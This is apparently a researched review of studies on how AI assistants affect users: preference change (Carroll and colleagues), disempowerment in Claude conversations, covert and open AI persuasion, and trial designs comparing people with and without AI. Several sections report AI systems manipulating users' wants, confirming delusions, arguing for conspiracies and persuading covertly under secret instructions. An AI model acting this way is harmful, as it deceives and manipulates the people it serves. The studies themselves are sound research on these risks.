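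| Bob's initial wants | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His wants at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| His final wants | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises either of the last two totals will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Systems that recommend posts or videos and learn from clicks come closest to using people's wants at each moment. Ordinary preference training comes closest to using final wants, since raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues note that these matches are somewhat simplified.

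Serving a user's initial wants gives the right result for Bob, but it can also trap people. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to have doubts. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial wants might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Serving initial wants can even mean pushing someone into a life he will dislike. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The system would still persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

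Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals in all.

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's wants at each moment | It pays to change wants if later approval outweighs early objections |
| Satisfy her final wants | It pays to change wants at once, because early objections don't count |
| Satisfy her initial wants | She is held to old wants, or pushed into something she will hate |
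| Satisfy the wants she would have had without the system | The system can't help her develop better wants, and may still push her into something she will hate |
| Satisfy her wants at each moment, but leave their development unchanged | All influence is forbidden, including good teaching |
| Satisfy her at the next step only | Some influence pays off immediately, as with clickbait, and the system can't plan ahead |
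| Satisfy one set of wants chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her wants |
| Act only if every set of wants she could have rates the results at least as good as doing nothing | One dissenting set of wants can block something good |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last goal themselves, along with a further rule for choosing among the policies that meet it. The goal resembles Sen's method of ranking options only where all reasonable weights agree. It protects Bob, because his initial self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it would also stop an assistant from teaching someone to enjoy statistics if one of her possible future selves would rather have been left alone. In several of the paper's examples, it rules out everything except doing nothing.

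Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same scores can look good in a different story. Suppose the system instead shows Bob statistics problems, which he hates at first and then loves. Many people would now want the system to go ahead, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell education from indoctrination.

The examples are very simple, with two possible cognitive states and scores that the system knows in advance. They prove that each goal can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because teachers and friends manage to help people whose wants are changing without a theory of which wants should count.

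Their model also has no direct way to represent whether Bob wants to become someone with different wants, though it can score what happens to him. Teachers and friends notice whether someone wants to change in this way. Pettigrew's character Giang is a very serious man who would like to be slightly less serious and thinks that spending time with his friend Gail would help. Gail would change what Giang wants, but Giang, unlike Bob, has asked for that.

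### Beliefs, values and actions

Perhaps it matters less which wants people end up with than how they come to have them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, develop a standard of this kind and apply it to real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgements are not authentic to her own values
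- her actions are out of line with her values

A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him without his noticing into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks.

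The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the models mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when Claude confirms a user's delusions, and the potential for distorted actions is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

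Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two kinds were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" that should have been "mild" counts as agreement. The study also looked at each conversation separately, although people's values probably change over many conversations.

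Some transcripts showed that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". The team found no such evidence of distorted value judgements in this sample, but people whose values an assistant had distorted might never realise it.

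To find out what users thought of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Where there were signs of actual harm, the results split:

| Kind of distortion | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs of harm |
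|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

One explanation is that people approve until they notice the harm. Someone who has adopted a false belief thinks she has learned something, while someone who regrets sending a message knows that it went badly. But the method also accounts for part of the low approval, because the AI models used expressions of regret as one sign of harm to values and actions. People who were harmed but felt no regret would mostly be missing from those two groups.

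Some users may also have rated potentially harmful conversations highly because they handed Claude a decision and were well served. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether preference training would make the problem worse. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used a standard reward model to pick the best reply to each prompt. The users' ratings might suggest that this would raise the share of disempowering replies, but the share did not change much.

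### Deference, lost skills and good reasons

Sharma and colleagues object to deference only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that go against the person's values. Patients defer to doctors, and children to their parents, often rightly. Suppose a man who knows he is tactless asks an assistant to write his apology to his sister, and the result expresses exactly what he feels. By the definition, he hasn't been disempowered. But if he does this regularly, the classifier may still flag his conversations, because it checks whether people are delegating personal decisions. The 8% for relationships may therefore include a lot of good help.

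Similarly, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people needed it to perceive, judge or act well. People who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and get where they want to go. It would count if a student never learned statistics and so might misread a drug trial when her mother is ill, but not if she only lost the ability to do calculations that software does better. If she has also stopped caring about the skill she lost, she has lost a lot by her original values but nothing by her present ones, and the standard doesn't specify which values to use.

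Persuasion is the hardest test, but the condition about accurate beliefs handles some cases well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The model could shift people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more than those who heard the case against. A ranking by approval would therefore have favoured the version that misled people, while the accuracy condition favours the version that argued against the conspiracy.

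That condition doesn't help when an assistant changes someone's values without saying anything false. B might tell the student, truthfully, about patients who died because doctors misread the evidence, and she might begin to care about statistics as a result. Most people would call that good teaching. In the forest example, an assistant changes what a man cares about by pressuring him, and Sharma and colleagues count that as disempowering. The difference must be that she was convinced and he was pressured, but the three conditions don't include a way to tell convincing from pressuring.

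Sharma and colleagues' standard depends on which values count as "authentic". By values they mean the deep principles that guide someone across many situations, which each person has to discover for herself. If her authentic values are the ones she had before using the assistant, the standard holds her to what she initially wanted, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of the therapy chatbot. If they are the ones she has afterwards, an assistant can meet the standard by changing her values thoroughly enough. If they are the ones she would have after informed reflection, the standard is a version of Railton's theory of what is good for people, and it is just as hard to find out what she would want if she were informed.

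So this standard doesn't avoid the dispute about welfare. Even its condition about beliefs is open to dispute, because the comforting lie disempowers the bereaved man, yet a hedonist may think he is better off with it. But the standard does make some cases easier. If a woman avoids her friends because an assistant wrongly convinced her that they were mocking her, she has reason to want the mistake corrected whether or not she still misses them. Researchers can look for mistakes like this without deciding whether her earlier or later preferences have authority.

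### How much an assistant can change

An AI model can be very persuasive when it openly tries to be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, mainly because it produced more information faster. But people don't usually go to an assistant to be argued with.

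Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

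| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

One reason for the small covert effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the product, but 40% still never heard about it. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the chatbot's argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing mention is also weaker than a debate, and the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation where it came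 up, compared with 212 for the open one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but often measured the covert arguments' effect weeks after people had heard them. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.10 when measured three weeks later.

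The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it (both by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation). A company that tried this might lose customers.

These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns, at least on a single issue and with instructions this restrained, but less so about the student. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, not what people wanted from their lives or from the chatbot. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when the conversation allowed it, whereas an assistant that does someone's homework affects her habits every time she uses it, without anyone intending to change her. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial came closer to measuring what people want from an assistant. Users of the sycophantic AI in that trial ended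 up almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to someone close to them.

The control group in Velez and colleagues' experiment also used a chatbot for all eight weeks, so the experiment can isolate the effect of the secret instructions, but not how using an ordinary chatbot for that long changed what people wanted.

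## Better than what: the choice of comparison

Everyone who runs a trial, including Velez and colleagues, has to choose what the control group will do, and that choice can make the same assistant look helpful, useless or harmful.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for effects that makes the comparison explicit. Suppose the outcome Y is a student's loneliness at the end of term, on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(A) is the score she would have if she used assistant A all term, Y(B) is her score if she used B, and Y(0) is her score if she used no AI. These are her *potential outcomes*. The effect on her of using A instead of B is Y(A) − Y(B). Statisticians write the average over a group with an E:

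effect of A compared with B = E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

effect of A compared with no AI = E[Y(A) − Y(0)]

The table gives invented scores for three students, where a lower score means less lonely.

| Student | Y(A) | Y(B) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| Ben | 50 | 52 | 42 |
| Chloe | 36 | 42 | 46 |
| Average | 42 | 46 | 42 |

A is better than B for all three students, by 4 points on average. Compared with no AI, A makes no difference on average, because it makes Chloe 10 points less lonely but Ben 8 points lonelier and Asha 2 points lonelier.

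We can observe only one of each student's three scores, so a randomised trial can estimate only the averages in the bottom row, and only for the columns that had a group assigned to them. A trial of A against B would show the 4-point difference but give no data on the last column.

A comparison with "no AI" also needs to specify what the person would do instead. Without an assistant, Asha might ring her sister, search the web or watch videos until three in the morning, and her loneliness score would probably depend on which she did.

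### Effects from different trials

Suppose one team tests chatbot A on people with depression and puts its control group on a waiting list. Another team tests chatbot B on similar people and gives its control group a self-help leaflet.

| Trial | Improvement with the chatbot | Improvement in the control group | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against a waiting list | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
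| B against a leaflet | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

A has the larger published effect, but B's users improved more. To compare the chatbots, a reader would have to know how much better a leaflet is than a waiting list:

A against B = (A against waiting list) − (B against leaflet) − (leaflet against waiting list)

If the people in the two trials were alike, the leaflet is worth 2 points more than the waiting list, and A is 1 point worse than B (4 − 3 − 2 = −1). But neither team tested the leaflet against the waiting list. If the second team recruited people who were about to get better anyway, the leaflet might be worth only half a point more, and A would be the better chatbot.

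Real trials of mental health chatbots are hard to compare for the same reason. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or to join a waiting list (104 people). Symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and also after eight.

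Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. This figure compares users with themselves at the start, so it doesn't isolate Therabot's effect. People tend to sign up for treatment when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month later without it. If symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot could account for only the remaining 31 percentage points.

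Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show which part of the treatment helped. Users received daily prompts to talk to Therabot, and those who did so spent about six hours with it on average. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. A workbook with daily reminders and the same staff monitoring might have produced some of the benefit. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to give the control group something active to do, and to compare Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

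For someone who can't get a therapist, a waiting list may be close to the right comparison, because she would otherwise wait. But people on a trial's waiting list know that an app is coming, and some may put off looking for other help.

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reports the first trial of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot. College students either used Woebot for two weeks or received written information about depression. Woebot reduced depression more, with *d* ≈ 0.44 according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Even if Therabot had twice this effect against its waiting list, we couldn't tell whether it was the better chatbot, because the trials had different control groups, participants and lengths.

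Some trials compare systems directly. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-week trial in which 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The researchers chose this comparison to isolate the contribution of generative AI. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot trial that compared a therapy chatbot with a general chatbot based on GPT-4o and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. A trial with three such groups can estimate both E[Y(A) − Y(B)] and E[Y(A) − Y(0)] for the same kind of people.

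### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of what happens after people ask an assistant for advice. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their choice of health, careers or relationships.

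The study randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen topic, with instructions that varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for practical steps, and whether they included the person's own details. The ninth, a control group, talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

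By then, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot gave tips about hobbies too, about 0.4 per exchange. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). This difference is small, since such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Two to three weeks later, the advice groups scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

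The trial compared advice from GPT-4o with a chat about hobbies with GPT-4o, and found no lasting difference. It can't show whether talking to GPT-4o has an effect, because everyone did it. The result would have been the same if both conversations had helped or harmed people equally. The paper's full title, which says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", therefore claims more than the trial supports.

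Luettgau and colleagues also point out that well-being in all the groups had roughly returned to its starting level by the second survey. This is some evidence against a large lasting effect, but like the 51% for Therabot, it is a before-and-after comparison, so we don't know how these people would have felt two or three weeks later if they hadn't had the conversation.

The early gap is ambiguous for a similar reason. It could arise because talking about a troubled marriage for 20 minutes makes people feel worse, or because talking about gardening cheers them up. The researchers think the hobby chats did cheer people up temporarily.

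People who followed the chatbot's advice felt better at the second survey than those who didn't. This was also true in the hobby group, where the difference was slightly larger (0.17 compared with 0.11). People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better, so these differences don't show that following the advice helped.

The trial also directly compares two versions of the AI advice. In half of the advice groups, GPT-4o had the person's demographic details, questionnaire answers and answers about the chosen topic, and in the other half it had none of these. People were randomly assigned to one version or the other, and the model and the length of the conversation were the same in both.

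| | With personal details | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | 77.7% | 73.6% |
| Well-being at the second survey | 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08) | – |

So people were slightly better off with the personalised version. Anyone deciding whether to give an assistant this information can use that result without knowing how people would have fared without AI. But the personalised version was no better than the hobby chat at the second survey, with a difference of almost exactly zero and an interval from 0.06 lower to 0.06 higher.

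### A fellow student, a chatbot and a diary

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues ran there to compare a chatbot with a human alternative. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

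Loneliness fell by about 9% among people who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now very old.

How well Sam did depends on which group it is compared with. Sam was worse for loneliness than another student and no better than a journal. But students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. The study had no group that did nothing, so the 2% could be the benefit of a small daily routine or the result of two more weeks at university.

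Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else.

There are more ordinary explanations too. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. So the trial compared a chatbot with a possible new friend on the same campus, and the two differed in more than who wrote the messages. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, and Dunn thinks a companion chatbot might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

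In a conference abstract, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a randomised study of 297 people, in which talking to a human reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) used different comparisons, so its findings don't necessarily contradict these results. In one experiment, people reported how lonely they felt after 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a chatbot posing as a human, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Doing nothing is dull, so a chatbot can easily be better than that for 15 minutes and still be worse than a fellow student over two weeks.

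Whether a fellow student is a fair comparison depends on who is choosing. A university that can fund either a companion app or a scheme that pairs up first-years should compare those two. But a student who opens an app at two in the morning has no fellow student waiting to reply to her, and she might otherwise lie awake.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also start with people who already use AI and take it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in summer 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day. Most used it mainly to get things done, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

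In one experiment, 306 people were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break gave the control group a similar task, to reduce the risk that being asked to stop would itself make people drop out or answer differently. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and could detect messages people sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations (*p* = 0.03), about half the conventional threshold for a small effect. They also saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not differ significantly from the control group's.

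Giving up a tool for work and information might make people less lonely because they turn to other people instead. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of an assistant, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention to the people they were with.

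The result doesn't conflict with Luettgau and colleagues' finding. Their trial compared two conversations with the same chatbot, so any effect of using a chatbot at all would cancel out. Zhao and colleagues compared nearly all AI use with almost none, a comparison much closer to E[Y(A) − Y(0)]. They also measured loneliness separately from broader well-being, on which they found no effect.

Dropout and noncompliance make the trial's loneliness result less certain. In the two-week group, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. If the people who left the control group were those whose social lives were improving, giving up AI would look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar estimates, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers. About a fifth of the people in the two-week group who finished the study had used AI when they weren't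 supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

People knew which group they were in. Those who went two weeks without AI earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who needs an AI assistant to keep her job, or to write in a second language, would probably have refused, and two weeks without it might have been much worse for her.

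Two weeks after the trial, the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. This group also reported still using AI less than the control group, so the later result may reflect continuing lower use, a lasting benefit of the break, or both.

The design measures what happens when people stop using ChatGPT. Someone who began using it in 2023 and gives it up in 2026 doesn't return to the life she would have had without it. She may have lost touch with the colleague she used to ask for help. The benefit of stopping was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years.

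Because the extension blocked all the major assistants, the trial can't show whether some are worse for loneliness than others. Researchers could use the same method to test this by blocking only one assistant and giving people another.

### Better than the person and better than the model

At work, there is often a third alternative besides a person with AI and a person without it, which is to let the AI do the task alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a hospital or a company should keep people and AI working together only if the combination beats both. If T is the result of the joint work, Y_H the result with the human alone and Y_A the result with the AI alone, it should be true that:

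E[T − Y_H] > 0 and E[T − Y_A] > 0

An organisation can also set a higher bar than zero, for example because joint work costs more.

To see whether the second condition matters in practice, they reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without a model's help. The data covered 8,723 judgements in six settings. Each judgement was a probability *p* that the patient had the condition, scored as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it wasn't. A probability of 80% scored 0.96 if the patient had the condition and 0.36 if not.

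| Setting | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.002 | −0.014 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | +0.019 | −0.025 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.011 | −0.016 |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.084 | −0.021 |
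| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.071 | −0.033 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. In the two settings with patient history, the gain over clinicians alone was within the margin of error. Results from a trial that compared clinicians only with and without AI would have supported giving them the model, but would not have shown that they would score higher still by copying its answer.

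These results aren't enough to justify letting the model work alone. The score covers one probability per case, while a radiologist may notice something on the X-ray that nobody asked about. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, so an earlier look may have influenced a later judgement. And patients may want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis.

In other work, people and AI together do better than either alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the agent solved 31.11%.

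The double test suits work that is done for its result. It would give the wrong answer for a statistics student who wants to learn, since an assistant working alone may well get the best marks on her assignments.

Once people and AI work together every day, an organisation no longer sees what either would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo propose having a person or the AI redo a random selection of tasks alone. For the other tasks, the organisation predicts what the missing result would have been. It then corrects the predictions using the tasks that somebody did redo, and gives each correction more weight if such tasks were unlikely to be chosen. If *q* is the chance that a task is redone and *m* is the predicted score, then the estimated gain on one task is:

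T − *m* if nobody redoes it

T − *m* − (Y_H − *m*)/*q* if a person redoes it alone

Suppose a doctor and a model together score 0.9 on a case, the prediction for the doctor alone is 0.8, and each case has a one in five chance of being redone by a doctor alone. If this case isn't redone, the estimated gain is 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1. If it is redone and the doctor scores only 0.7, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.8 + (0.8 − 0.7)/0.2, or 0.6. The true gain is 0.2, which is the average of the two estimates weighted by their chances (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). Over many cases, the errors therefore even out, even if the predictions are poor. The method saves a lot of expert time, but it still needs people who are able and willing to do some of the work without AI.

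### Programmers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run into difficulty with that last requirement. Its first trial of AI and programmers went smoothly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the software projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do. For each task, chance then decided whether they could use AI. The researchers measured the effect as:

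S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

If a typical task took 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, S would be −20%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

The trial took place between February and June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. Becker and colleagues also warned that the slowdown might apply only to experts working on large projects they knew well.

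Even so, these developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 39 percentage points, after months of using it on some tasks and not on others. A user who says that an assistant saves her an hour a day has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. When surveys ask people how much AI helps them, the answers are guesses of this kind.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off.

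Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks they least want to do without it. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. The average saving is 30%. If she submits only the first 60 because she is unwilling to do the others without AI, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits.

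METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI, depending on how METR asked. Part of the difference comes from what the work with AI is compared to. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days. She is much faster at that task, but without AI she would have skipped the display and done something more useful.

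METR has doubts about these answers. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Looking back, the median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the developers in that trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different, and speed isn't the same as value, but the survey respondents may have made the same kind of overestimate.

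### When people won't go without AI

To get around the problem, METR is considering paying people more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from picking their tasks but might make even more of them refuse to join.

Even with willing participants, how well people do without AI can change as they get used to having it. The more an assistant weakens what people can do alone, the more beneficial it looks in a trial that takes it away briefly. For the programmer who scored 90 with her assistant in July and 60 without it, taking it away for a day would show a benefit of 30 points. If six months of use had weakened her skills further, so that she scored only 40 alone but still 90 with the assistant, the same test would show a benefit of 50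 points.

The alternative also depends on other people. The potential outcomes above are defined as if a person's result depends only on what she herself uses. But if a participant in Zhao and colleagues' trial asked a coworker for ideas, the coworker probably still had AI and may have had time to spare because of it. If the whole office gave up AI for two weeks, the coworker might be too busy to talk, but everyone would also have more reason to ask each other for help. A trial that takes AI away from scattered individuals can't show whether people would help each other more or less.

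Control conditions that researchers call "no AI" often include some AI. Becker and colleagues let developers use search engines on tasks where AI was forbidden, but search engines sometimes use AI. If researchers repeated Bean and colleagues' medical trial today and told the control group to use whatever they normally would at home, many participants might open ChatGPT. The trial would then compare two assistants, even if the researchers still called the control group "usual care".

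Trials that compare one assistant with another avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody has to give up AI. They are enough for someone who has already decided to use an assistant and wants to know which one. But they can't detect a harm that all assistants share. If every assistant makes people equally lonelier by leading them to ask their friends for less help, even a perfect trial of two assistants will find no difference in loneliness between their users.

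To find such a harm, researchers could ask people to give up AI for one purpose, such as advice about their friends, and keep using it for everything else. More people, including some who need AI for their jobs, might agree to that than to two weeks without any AI.

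## Effects now and effects later

A study's findings can depend as much on when researchers measure an outcome as on what they compare. An AI assistant may help a pupil finish today's homework but leave them less able to do later homework alone. A trial that ended the same day would record the benefit but miss the later harm.

### A mathematics exam without AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured both immediate and later effects in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes. One group practised problems with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third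 had GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50. The exam figure for GPT Tutor comes from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

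Pupils who used GPT Base scored higher than pupils who used a textbook during practice, but lower in the exam. Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored higher than those who used GPT Base both times. A trial that compared only the two assistants could have identified the better one from practice scores, but it would not have shown that pupils with GPT Base would have learned more without it.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils relied on GPT Base to answer the practice problems and so didn't learn how to solve them. In surveys, pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, although they had, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Asking pupils which assistant taught them most would therefore have been a poor substitute for the exam.

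The exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasted until the end of the year. The main change between practice and exam was whether pupils had the assistant. Someone who only needs the problems solved, and will always have an assistant, might reasonably care more about the practice score. Bastani and colleagues reply that AI makes mistakes and people need skills to check its work. That was a strong argument about GPT-4, the model behind both tools, which came out in March 2023 and is now very old. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that also makes it easier for pupils to depend on them.

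### Four weeks with ChatGPT

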